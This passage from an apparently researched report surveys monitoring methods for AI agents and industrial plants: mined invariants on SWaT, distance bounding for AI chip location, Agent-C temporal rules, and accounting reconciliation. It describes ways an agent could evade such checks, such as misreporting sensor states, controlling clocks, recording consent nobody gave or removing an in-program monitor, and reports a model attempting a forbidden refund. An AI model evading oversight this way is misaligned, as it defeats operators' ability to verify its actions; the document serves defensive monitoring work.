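Other models use all the sensors at once. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict SWaT's next readings from the previous 60 seconds and set its threshold so that one normal reading in a thousand would cause a false alarm. On the test recording, the false alarm rate was nearly six in a thousand. Their mined rules, tuned to the same limit, stayed close to one in a thousand.

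Another difficulty is that recordings of normal operation contain no examples of misbehaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues produced some by making small changes to SWaT's controller programs. They trained a classifier to separate the resulting abnormal data from normal data, then used statistical tests to check whether the boundary it had learned could serve as an invariant. Of these methods, this comes closest to learning from a misbehaving controller, although the altered programs did not write false reports. The invariants cover relations between sensors but leave out the states of pumps and valves. Yoong and colleagues add that generating data in this way raises safety and resource problems.

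### Rules that language models write or interpret

The slowest part of the design approach is the expert's case-by-case analysis, and *InvarLLM* (2024) uses a language model for part of it. The model proposes invariants, and a program then tests them against recorded data. On SWaT and WADI, the rules that passed had 100% precision, meaning every alarm was justified. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the rules missed, since a detector that raised a single correct alarm would also score 100%.

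In *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) use language models mainly to interpret rules. Because a detailed digital twin is expensive to build and has to be updated whenever the plant changes, they use a statistical summary of normal operation instead. A program groups stretches of sensor data by which pumps and valves were on, then records each group's normal range for 13 features, including average level, trend and variability. One language model turns these ranges into short sentences. When new data arrives, a numerical check decides the clear cases, and a second language model explains the result to the operator or decides the case if the check was inconclusive.

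Woo and colleagues keep raw readings away from the language model because they expect it to invent patterns in them. A test described in Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* suggests that they were right to be careful. Researchers ran SWaT's data through a detector based on a language model. It needed more than their machine's 96 gigabytes of memory to cover the whole plant. When they applied it to one part of the plant at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly in all but one part, and they couldn't tell why it had raised any of them.

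A language model's typical error is to write a plausible rule that is wrong for the particular plant. Testing against recordings removes the rules that the recordings contradict, but it can't check rules about situations that weren't recorded. If the same model also runs the plant as an AI agent, it may misread a manual the same way in both roles, and the monitor would then accept the agent's mistake. An engineer can reduce this risk by checking the proposed rules against the drawings, but this requires some of the labour that the language model was supposed to save.

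### Labour, false alarms and clean data

| Source of rules | What it needs | Human work | False alarms in tests | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design documents | drawings, control logic, an expert | high | none in 21 days with eight rules (Yoong and colleagues); 0.51% of normal SWaT readings with 38 rules (Feng and colleagues) | inexact limits, missing relations between distant stages |
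| Mining | a long, clean log | low | 0.03% or 0.12% of normal SWaT readings, depending on the setting (Feng and colleagues) | habits mistaken for laws, rare operations |
| Trained models | a long, clean log | low, plus tuning | 0.04% or 0.57% for a neural network on SWaT (Feng and colleagues) | alarms that are hard to explain, new ways of running the plant |
| Language models | documents or learned ranges, and a clean log | low, plus review | none (*InvarLLM*); almost constant alerts (Help Net Security) | plausible but wrong rules |

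These percentages are shares of one-second readings, so at 0.51% a monitor would be in false alarm for about seven minutes a day, and at 0.12% for under two minutes. How often that would interrupt an operator depends on whether those seconds are clustered or scattered through the day.

Only the design approach works without a clean recording, and clean recordings are harder to obtain than they sound. SWaT's normal data originally included the half hour of maintenance mentioned earlier, when a tank's level changed without any metered flow. Mining keeps only rules that have no exceptions, so it would have silently dropped any rule that those readings broke.

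Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much contaminated training data harms trained detectors. They trained 11 types of detector on "normal" data to which they had added attack readings from SWaT, equal to between 1% and 10% of the clean data. Detectors that judge a reading by its distance from similar readings were harmed most, presumably because an attack reading no longer looks isolated when the training data contains others like it. Several simpler statistical detectors held up fairly well, and neural networks fell in between. Adding random noise to normal readings did comparatively little harm.

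A detector's score after clean training did not predict how well it would withstand contamination, so an operator can't choose a detector by its published results alone. Contamination may do more harm in practice than Ozbek and colleagues found, because they set every alarm threshold on correctly labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have. They also did not test any rule-mining method or any data produced by an AI agent.

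### How many attacks the rules catch

Coverage is the share of harmful events that violate at least one invariant in use. The most detailed recent figures come from Nijsse and colleagues, who needed them to protect an intrusion detector that several plants train together. Each plant keeps its readings private and shares only model updates, so the coordinator can't inspect the data behind them. A compromised plant could therefore train the detector to classify a certain attack as normal.

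Nijsse and colleagues screen the training data before it can influence the detector. Each row of data is one set of readings, taken every five seconds, and the screen rejects a batch if more than 1% of its rows break an invariant. A plant can prove cryptographically, without revealing its readings, that a sample of rows from its batch complies. The proof does not show that the plant then trained on that batch, and Nijsse and colleagues leave this gap to future work.

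The screen can stop an attack from entering the training data only if the attack breaks a rule, so Nijsse and colleagues checked every recorded attack on SWaT. Five mined rules (three linking a pump or valve to a flow, and two tank balances) caught the 12 of 35 attacks mentioned earlier. One of the attacks they missed lasted ten hours and drained water through the system that washes the filters. Nijsse and colleagues then relaxed the mining program's requirements, which produced nine rules and raised coverage to 20 of 35. The ten-hour attack broke one of the new balances in 89% of its rows. Because they changed the settings after seeing what the first set had missed, 20 of 35 probably somewhat overstates the share of new attacks the rules would catch.

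On WADI, seven rules covered 3 of 14 attacks. On HAI, the installation with the steam turbine, the program found no useful rules. The screen rejected none of the 25 honest batches, but it would have rejected one if the limit had been 0.5% instead of 1%.

A live alarm using these rules would not have this clean record. In SWaT, 0.36% of normal rows broke at least one of the nine rules, so a monitor that sounded at every broken rule would sound falsely for about 62 rows a day. The screen can ignore these rows because it judges whole batches, and Nijsse and colleagues describe screening as easier than detection in a running plant.

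When an adversary knew the invariants, the tests and the tolerances and adapted its batches to them, the nine-rule screen still admitted 63% of those batches. Overall, the screen removed 78% of the damage (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Damage here means the drop in the detector's ability to recognise the attacks that the adversary wanted to hide.

Other counts of attacks caught on the same recording vary widely. Nijsse and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Geumhwan Cho in the journal *Mathematics*, in which mined invariants flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Feng and colleagues found as many as 33.

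| Rules tested on SWaT | Attacks caught | When an attack counts as caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five mined rules (Nijsse and colleagues) | 12 of 35 | more than 1% of its rows break a rule |
| Nine mined rules (Nijsse and colleagues) | 20 of 35 | the same |
| Mined rules (Cho) | 13 to 16 of 36 | the rules flag it |
| 38 design rules (Feng and colleagues) | 18 of 36 | alarms are more frequent than in normal operation (0.51%) |
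| 5,805 mined rules (Feng and colleagues) | 19 of 36 | the same (0.03%) |
| 17,737 mined rules (Feng and colleagues) | 33 of 36 | the same (0.12%) |

Part of the gap comes from the last column. With a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, a ten-minute attack counts as caught if it breaks a rule for just one second. But even when Feng and colleagues required alarms during an attack to reach five times the false-alarm rate, the largest rule set still caught 31 attacks. On average, it raised alarms for about half of an attack's duration.

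Feng and colleagues mined two sets of rules with the same γ, but lowered θ from 0.32 to 0.08 for the larger set, which therefore also includes rules about less common situations. The larger set detected 33 attacks, up from 19, but raised roughly four times as many false alarms. Their neural network caught between 6 and 11 attacks, depending on its threshold. That comparison is a little unfair to prediction-based methods, because the network used a stateless test, and CUSUM might have caught some of the slower attacks.

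In all these counts, researchers who knew the plant chose the attacks. The two hackfests at SWaT, which tested Adepu and Mathur's invariants against invited teams, were a better test in this respect because outsiders decided what to attack. How many attacks a set of rules catches also depends on where the monitor gets its data, as with Water Defense, which runs inside the controllers. A percentage computed from a stored recording doesn't account for this.

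### Why coverage follows the metering

Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable tank balance in WADI, even though it has 67 sensors to SWaT's 24, because consumers draw water from the network through pipes without meters. When a tank's outflow is unknown, its level can fall at almost any rate without contradicting the balance. One meter on the right pipe would help with this, but more sensors elsewhere in the network don't.

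SWaT has similar gaps. Nijsse and colleagues also excluded its drifting chemical analysers from the mining, so none of their rules would detect a false acidity reading. They attribute the attacks that Cho's rules missed to stages without meters and to changes small enough to look like normal noise.

With the looser setting, Feng and colleagues' mined rules caught all 15 types of attack on WADI, the same network where Nijsse and colleagues covered 3 of 14. The two studies define "caught" differently, but the kind of rule probably matters more. Nijsse and colleagues looked only for physical relations, which need a meter at each end. Feng and colleagues accepted any regularity, including patterns in how the controllers operate, and such a pattern can link two pumps that have no flow meter between them.

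The second approach is clearly better for a plant whose control program never changes, but less clearly so for a plant run by an AI agent. The agent may have good reasons to change the plant's habits, and each change would produce false alarms until engineers mined new rules from data the agent had helped to produce. Physical relations cover fewer events but remain valid whoever is in control. An operator could use both, asking the agent what it is doing when a habit is broken and inspecting the plant when a physical relation is broken. The studies above did not try this.

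Nijsse and colleagues note that operators can check which parts of a plant its mined rules cover before relying on them. Operators could also list the harmful things an agent might do, such as overfilling a tank, skipping a filter wash or under-dosing a chemical, and check whether each would break a rule. If one wouldn't, they can either install another meter or keep that decision away from the agent.

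Some detectors also use non-physical data to catch more attacks. *SC-GAT* combines SWaT's sensor readings with logs of its network traffic, which may show an intrusion before it affects the water. The logs are less useful against an agent with legitimate access, because its commands would look like ordinary traffic.

### Why a high score on one dataset can mislead

SWaT's 35 attacks last about 15 hours in total, and the attack that drained the filter system accounts for ten of those hours. If the score is the share of attack time detected, a detector that caught only that attack would score about two-thirds. This explains most of the difference on that measure between Nijsse and colleagues' two rule sets. Five rules covered 10% of the attack rows and nine covered 82%, although the nine rules covered fewer than twice as many attacks. Feng and colleagues' design rules show the same effect,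 flagging 76% of all attack seconds but an average of only 30% of the seconds in each attack.

How detections are counted matters just as much. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attack readings detected and runs from 0 to 1. *SC-GAT* scored 0.28 when every reading counted separately and 0.92 under a common convention called point adjustment. Point adjustment treats a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it, so one correct alarm in a ten-minute attack counts as detecting all 600 seconds. This is defensible if a single alarm is enough to send someone to the pump. But it also inflates the score of a detector that raises alarms at random, because at least one of them is likely to fall within a long attack.

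Studies that use SWaT don't all count the same attacks. Pinto et al. (2026) report that their model identified 24 of 26 "relevant" attack scenarios, while other studies count 35, 36 or 41, so 24 of 26 is not comparable with 20 of 35. Leaving out attacks that a method was never meant to catch may be reasonable, but an operator wants to know about those too.

An overall score can also hide a specific weakness. When Nijsse and colleagues let poisoned data into their shared detector, its ability to recognise the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points, but its overall F1 score did not fall. An overall score could similarly hide the errors of an agent that misreports one pump and is accurate about everything else.

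Researchers could reduce these problems by testing on more data. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists SWaT recordings up to March 2026, but Nijsse and colleagues still used the December 2015 one. Rules tuned for years against the same few dozen attacks may fit those attacks better than they fit the plant. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) add in *Between Zeros and Ones* that labelling data only as "normal" or "attack" can hide how differently attacks behave. They sort behaviour in SWaT, WADI and HAI into drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching.

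Results broken down this way would be more useful for supervising an AI agent than a single percentage. An agent that under-reports a flow by a constant amount makes the tank balance drift, while one that reports a running pump as off produces a sudden mismatch. A monitor could be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other. None of these studies measured coverage for either case.

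## Limits on speed, motion and the order of events

A tank balance needs a meter on every pipe, and much of an AI agent's work involves no pipes. But most of the agent's records include a time, and many also include a place. Two records with both are enough for a simple check, because people, vehicles and signals take time to travel between places.

### Travel speed and minimum durations

Suppose a company's records show an account logging in from New York and, two hours later, from London. The cities are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so the account's owner would have had to travel at about 2,800 km/h, roughly three times the speed of an airliner. Either one of the records is false or two actors are using the same account.

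In practice neither the places nor the times are exact. Log-in software usually infers the place from an internet address, which may be wrong by tens of kilometres. A monitor can allow for this by raising the alarm only if

(distance − r₁ − r₂) / (time between records + δ) > highest plausible speed

Here r₁ and r₂ are the largest errors expected in the two places, and δ is the largest error expected in the time between them. If each place may be off by 50 km, log-ins from two cities 90 km apart never raise an alarm, however close together in time they are. The formula doesn't account for relays. An employee in New York who connects through a company server in London breaks the speed limit without doing anything wrong, so the company has to list its own relays as exceptions.

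The check works for people because a person can be in only one place at a time. An AI agent may run as several copies in different data centres, so log-ins from New York and London one second apart may be normal. The speed limit is more useful for checking the movements of vehicles, drones, technicians or anything else the agent moves or sends. If an agent reports that the same technician inspected a pump in Leeds at noon and another in Bristol, about 270 km away, half an hour later, at least one of the inspections did not happen as reported.

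Many jobs also have a minimum duration. Heating 1,000 litres of water from 20 to 60 °C takes about 167 megajoules, so a 10-kilowatt heater needs at least four hours and 39 minutes. An agent that reports finishing the job in one hour is wrong about the volume, the temperature or the time. A report of six hours passes the check but may still be false, because the limit only rules out times that are too short.

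### Distance from a timed reply

No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, whose speed c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A verifier can use this to limit how far away a responder is. The verifier sends a question, starts a stopwatch and stops it when the answer arrives. If the responder is at distance d, the signals have covered at least 2d, so the round-trip time T is at least 2d/c. Rearranging gives the distance-bounding rule, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum turned into a security protocol in 1993:

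d ≤ c × T / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the responder within 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km.

The bound works in one direction only. The measured time is

T = 2d/c + extra

where "extra" covers detours, slow cables, queues and the time the responder spends computing its answer. None of these can be negative, so c × T / 2 is never smaller than the true distance. A responder in the next room that waits 10 milliseconds before answering could, for all the verifier knows, be 1,500 km away. A responder 5,000 km away needs at least 33 milliseconds and has no way to answer in 10. The verifier can thus prove that a responder is near but never that it is far. It also makes sense to send many questions and keep the fastest reply, which gives the tightest bound.

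The proof fails if the responder can guess the question, because it can then send its answer early. It also fails if the verifier subtracts too much for computing time. If the verifier allows 5 milliseconds for a computation that the responder finishes in 1, the responder can seem 600 km nearer than it is.

### Checking where AI chips are

The most prominent current use of the rule concerns AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, and smugglers move them to China through other countries. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that trusted "landmark" servers at known locations send queries to chips and time the replies. A key stored in each chip would prove which chip had replied.

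IAPS illustrates the idea with real transmission times to a landmark in Osaka. It multiplies the one-way time by 200,000 km/s, the approximate speed of light in glass fibre. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Where the chip is | One-way time to Osaka | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
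| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the check assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, it can rule out China for the chip in Tokyo but not for the one in Shanghai, which gives a regulator a reason to investigate the Shanghai chip. If it assumes vacuum speed, it can't rule out China for the honest Tokyo chip either, because Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. After some experiments with real landmarks, IAPS expects that the vacuum bound would fail to clear honest chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

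The fibre bound is more useful but less secure, since a radio or laser link can carry signals faster than glass does. IAPS thinks beating the bound this way would take a lot of effort and might not be feasible. Some location programs convert delays into distances using typical public internet speeds, which are slower still, so an owner with an unusually fast private line can make a chip seem nearer than it is. Only the vacuum bound depends on physics alone, and a regulator who wants fewer false alarms has to accept less certainty.

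Network delays generally increase with distance. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes the correlation as strong and cites methods accurate to a few hundred metres, but names indirect routes and congestion as sources of error. These errors can be large. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500, and gives nearly equal average round-trip times from Seoul to Shanghai and from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. It puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km.

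More landmarks help narrow down a chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes drawing a circle around each landmark and taking the area where the circles overlap as the chip's likely location. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a landmark close to the chip can make the measurement very precise. The paper also suggests protecting the owner's privacy by having a secure device time the signals itself and disclose only that it is in a permitted area.

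An owner can still add delay to make a chip's location less certain. To counter this, IAPS proposes a fixed time limit. If a chip responds too slowly, the regulator treats its location as unproven, so adding delay works against the owner. An adversary who takes over a landmark can falsify the times directly, so the landmarks need protection as well.

These checks locate the device that answers, which may not be the chip in question. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key and leave a decoy to answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it identified the right chip 98.8%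 of the time from one run and every time from the better of two.

Timing is the harder part. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, in which light travels more than twice the distance to the Moon. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance bound calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum would loosen by about 4,350 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary could use such variation to hide a longer journey, or gain time by running the program faster. Their experiment tested whether the fingerprints identify chips and did not measure distances.

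### The dispute over chip tracking

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have already built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips. It puts the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The method doesn't work between export and installation, because chips can't respond while they are packed for shipping.

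Fake hardware is hard to pass off as real in a timed challenge. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied serial-number stickers. Such a replica would pass a quick check of its label, but it could not respond correctly to a landmark's challenge unless someone had also extracted the real chip's key.

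Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that industry groups called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

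Another objection is that buyers abroad won't trust chips that report on them. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's page campaigning for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, says the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. That answers the worry about shutdown, but a foreign buyer may still dislike the tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context.

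CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that timed replies, backed by physical inspections, are the most robust and feasible approach, but that they have "significant shortcomings" which have received too little attention. It predicts that timed replies will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

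The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law by November. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its own export compliance programmes. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and combines server data with communication delays. Nvidia's checks leave the measurement with the company that sells the chips, an arrangement CSET advises against.

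These schemes check where hardware is but don't monitor what an AI agent running on it does. An operator could use the method more narrowly, for example to confirm that the controller answering the monitor is inside the plant. The controller would have to reply very quickly, since even a 10-microsecond round trip would allow it to be up to 1.5 km away. None of the work described here tried this.

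### Vehicles and drones

The laws of motion, as well as a top speed, limit how a machine can move. Its position changes by speed × time and its speed by acceleration × time. Its engine and brakes limit the acceleration. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs three seconds and 45 metres to stop. A report that it is standing still one second later is false unless the car has hit something.

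Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a monitor for drones and rovers on this principle. They fitted a state-space model, like those described earlier for tanks, to the way a vehicle responds to its commands. They called the fitted relation a control invariant because it depends on the vehicle's control program as well as on physics. The monitor adds up the residuals over a short period before it raises an alarm.

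A linear model of a drone's motion becomes inaccurate at steep angles. A drone that tilts by an angle θ while keeping its height accelerates sideways at g × tan θ, ignoring air resistance, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For small angles, a linear model can use g × θ, with θ in radians. At 10 degrees the two differ by about 1%. At 30 degrees the true acceleration is 5.66 metres per second squared and the linear estimate is 5.14, so after one second the predicted speed is wrong by about half a metre per second. The monitor could mistake a sharp turn for an attack unless engineers raised the tolerance.

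Quinonez and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *SAVIOR*, which uses the nonlinear equations of motion and a CUSUM test. They tested it on widely used open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles. Better equations don't remove every source of false alarms. A drone holding its position in a steady wind has to tilt, so a model that ignores wind predicts that the drone is moving.

Both teams were defending vehicles against outsiders, such as someone who sends a drone false satellite-navigation signals. Neither tested an AI agent that flies the drone and lies about the flight. Choi and colleagues inserted their monitor into the vehicle's own control program, which makes sense if the threat comes from outside. But an agent that can rewrite that program could remove the monitor, so an operator would need to run the monitor on separate hardware with its own motion sensor.

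Cars that broadcast their position and speed to one another can check each other's messages in a similar way. A car that travels at 30 metres a second and sends ten messages a second should report successive positions about 3 metres apart. Satellite positions can easily be wrong by that much, so a receiver should compare positions over several messages rather than judge each one alone. The receiver can also reject a message from a car that claims to be beyond radio range or in the same spot as another car.

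These checks catch carelessly faked messages, but a sender can compute a smooth, physically possible path for a car that doesn't exist. A digital signature doesn't help much, because it proves who sent the message, not whether the message is true. The receiver needs its own radar or camera reading. The checks can also reject a true message that other drivers urgently need, because a car that has just crashed stops faster than its brakes allow.

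### Rules about order

Some rules govern the order of events. A company may forbid payment before approval, or require a shop's agent to confirm who a customer is before showing an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a program that enforces such rules on agents built from language models. Unlike the monitors described so far, it works before the action happens.

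Agent-C keeps a trace, a numbered list of every tool the agent has used, with the inputs and outputs. A tool here is any function the agent can call, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. Developers write rules in a small language. A rule against unapproved payments might read:

Before(pay(invoice = i), True, approve(invoice = j), i == j)

This means for every payment at step t, the trace must contain an approval of the same invoice at an earlier step. "True" means the rule applies to all payments, with no further condition. Other kinds of rule require something to happen afterwards or forbid certain inputs altogether.

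When the model drafts a tool call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and looks up any facts the rules depend on, such as who owns an order. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. If some continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the draft and has the model try again. After too many failures, it records an error instead of making the call.

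The solver has to consider what the agent could do next because some rules require a later action. If a rule says that every opened file must later be closed, the agent may open a file as long as it could still close it afterward. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error. The rules set the order of actions but no deadlines, so an agent told to close a valve after opening it could comply ten hours later, after the tank had overflowed.

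### What the 100% covers

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. They added 17 tasks for each business in which a customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
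| Shop | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Airline | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Shop, malicious customer | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Airline, malicious customer | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |

In one case, the rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there even though its instructions contained the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

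The checks did not make these two models less useful. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the ordinary shop tasks within the rules, up from 76.5%, and GPT-5 completed 42.8% of the airline tasks, up from 38.0%. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. An open model, Qwen3-32B, took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task, up from 333.

Agent-C blocks every call that the solver rejects, and Kamath and colleagues prove that any call it lets through complies with the rules as written. Agent-C's 100% score therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but doesn't show that the rules cover everything harmful. For instance, the payment rule above lets an agent pay an invoice twice after a single approval, because that approval satisfies the rule both times. It also lets the agent pay a different amount from the one approved.

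The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while Agent-C is checking it. If a colleague withdraws an approval between the check and the payment, the payment still goes out. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through Agent-C. If an agent made a payment by reaching the bank another way, the payment would not appear in the trace.

Where a rule requires the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an additional tool that only records the consent in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so the record isn't an independent measurement, and a mistaken or dishonest agent could satisfy the rule by recording consent that nobody gave. The adversarial tests don't address this, because the adversary in them is a customer and the agent isn't trying to get around the checks. A company worried about the agent could record consent directly from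 the customer's own click.

Agent-C is also more of a gate than a tripwire. It steers the model towards an acceptable call, so an operator who looked only at completed actions would see nothing wrong. The discarded drafts may be more informative than the completed actions. An agent that tries forty times in a week to pay unapproved invoices needs attention even if every attempt fails, so the operator should log the attempts and set an alarm on them.

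### What a broken rule tells the investigator

Nothing can break a law of physics, so a record that appears to break one is wrong somewhere. For example, an investigator can be sure there is an error if the records show a 10-kilowatt heater warming more water in an hour than its power allows. But people do break rules that other people made, so a log that shows a payment before its approval may be accurate, and the investigator has to find out why someone paid early. There may be a good reason, such as an emergency repair that a manager approved by telephone.

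An agent can also satisfy a company's approval rule while defeating its purpose, either by getting an approval for the wrong reasons or by creating one. To satisfy a limit set by the speed of light, it must actually be close enough or falsify the measurement.

Many useful limits fall in between. An airliner's speed and the speed of light in fibre are limits of present equipment, and better equipment can exceed them. The pump patterns that programs mined from WADI's recordings show how a control system usually behaves. Some rules about order are physical. A parcel can't arrive before it leaves, and a laboratory can't measure a sample before someone has taken it. Labelling each rule with its origin helps whoever receives the alarm know whether to start by doubting the record or by questioning the action.

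### Whose clock to trust

Speed is distance divided by time, so an agent that controls the clock can make any movement appear to meet a speed limit. If it changes the interval between the New York and London log-ins from two hours to eight, the implied speed falls from 2,800 km/h to about 700 km/h, which is possible by airliner. In the same way, it can change the heater's recorded time from an impossible one hour to a plausible five. These checks therefore need a trusted clock as another independent measurement, and the agent must not be able to set it or choose which times are recorded.

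Distance bounding needs only one such clock. The landmark times both the question and the answer, so the chip's clock doesn't affect the result. Timing a one-way signal would require two clocks that agree, and at the speed of light in a vacuum, each millisecond of disagreement would shift the measured distance by 300 km. IAPS notes that a chip designed to lock itself when it can't prove its location might need a reliable clock of its own to measure the time since its last proof.

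Agent-C avoids the problem because a single program handles every call and numbers the steps. Companies often keep approvals in one system and payments in another, each with its own clock. If the approval system's clock is two minutes fast, an approval given at 10:00 is recorded at 10:02, and a payment made at 10:01 appears to come before the approval. If that clock is slow, an approval given after the payment can appear to come before it. When each clock may be off by up to a minute, the monitor can determine the order only if the two recorded times differ by more than two minutes.

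Random codes can prove the order of events without comparing clocks. The approval system can issue a random code with each approval, and the payment system can refuse any payment that doesn't include it. If nobody could have known the code earlier, the payment must have come after the approval. A landmark's unpredictable question proves order in the same way, since the chip can't answer before the question arrives. The agent must not be able to generate the codes itself, or it could pay first and issue itself an approval afterwards.

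## Accounts that must balance

An agent can follow a rule that approval must come before payment and still pay the wrong amount or pay for goods that never arrived. Bookkeepers developed checks for these errors long before computers existed. People count money exactly, so these checks can have a tolerance of one cent, whereas a check that relies on a tank gauge needs a wider tolerance.

### What double entry proves

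Suppose an agent that keeps a small company's books buys a spare pump for $2,000 and pays from the company's bank account. Under double-entry bookkeeping, it records the purchase in two accounts at once:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $2,000 | |
| Bank | | $2,000 |

A debit increases something the company owns and a credit reduces it. For debts and the owners' share, the effects are reversed. The debits and credits in every entry must be equal, which preserves the accounting equation:

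assets = liabilities + equity

Liabilities are what the company owes, and equity is what would be left for the owners if it paid its debts. If the company started with $10,000 in the bank, no debts and $10,000 of equity, it now has $8,000 in the bank and a $2,000 pump, and the two sides still match. If the agent had typed $200 instead of $2,000 in the credit column, debits would exceed credits by $1,800. That difference is a residual, and here any residual means an error.

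A balanced entry shows only that its two sides are equal. The books would still balance if the agent had invented the pump purchase, recorded it twice or left out some other purchase. They would also balance if the agent had booked the pump as a repair, which would understate the company's equipment and its profit by $2,000. Accounting software usually rejects an entry with unequal sides, so an agent using it will rarely trigger this alarm, whether it is honest or not.

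Full financial statements add more relations of this kind. The change in cash on the cash-flow statement must equal the change in cash on the balance sheet, and profit that the owners don't take out must be added to equity. These relations catch many slips, but they only compare the company's figures with each other, so they are a weaker test than a tank balance, which includes a measurement of the water.

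### Comparing the books with somebody else's

To get a comparable test, a bookkeeper needs a record that somebody else keeps. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events, kept by different parties, and explaining every difference. The usual outside record is the bank statement. Suppose the ledger shows $8,000 in the bank at the end of the month while the bank shows $8,430:

| Item | Amount |
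|---|---|
| Balance in the company's ledger | $8,000 |
| Payment sent on the last day that the bank has not yet processed | +$450 |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | −$20 |
| Balance on the bank's statement | $8,430 |

The bookkeeper adds the fee to the ledger. The $450 needs no correction, but if the explanation is right, the payment should appear on the next statement. An agent could hide almost any gap for a month by calling it a payment in transit, so the monitor should keep a list of these open items and raise an alarm when one stays open for more than a few days. With money, most of the noise comes from timing, so a limit on age serves the same purpose as a tolerance for a water level.

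Comparing the ledger's balance with the bank's is not enough. If the ledger omits a $300 receipt and a $300 payment, the two balances still agree. The monitor has to match the ledger against the bank statement line by line to find both omissions. It also has to get the statement directly from the bank, not through the agent.

Even a perfect match with the bank leaves a gap. The bank can confirm that $2,000 went to a certain supplier, but it doesn't know whether the supplier sent a pump. Companies deal with this by comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice before they pay, a procedure called three-way matching. Suppose the agent orders ten valves at $40 each, the warehouse counts eight on arrival, and the supplier sends an invoice for ten. The rules are:

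quantity paid for ≤ quantity received

price paid = price ordered

The company should therefore pay $320 of the $400 and ask about the other two valves. Matching also catches two problems that a simple approval rule misses. An inflated price would differ from the order, and a second payment for the same valves would have no delivery left to match, as long as the software counts each delivery only once.

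The protection comes from having three independent parties: a buyer, a warehouse and a supplier. If a single AI agent places orders, records deliveries and enters invoices, all three documents give the same party's account of what happened. Having a person count the deliveries or a scale weigh them restores some of the independence. Services are harder to check, because a month of consulting can't be counted on delivery, and the person who confirms the work is often the one who commissioned it.

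### Madoff and the missing options

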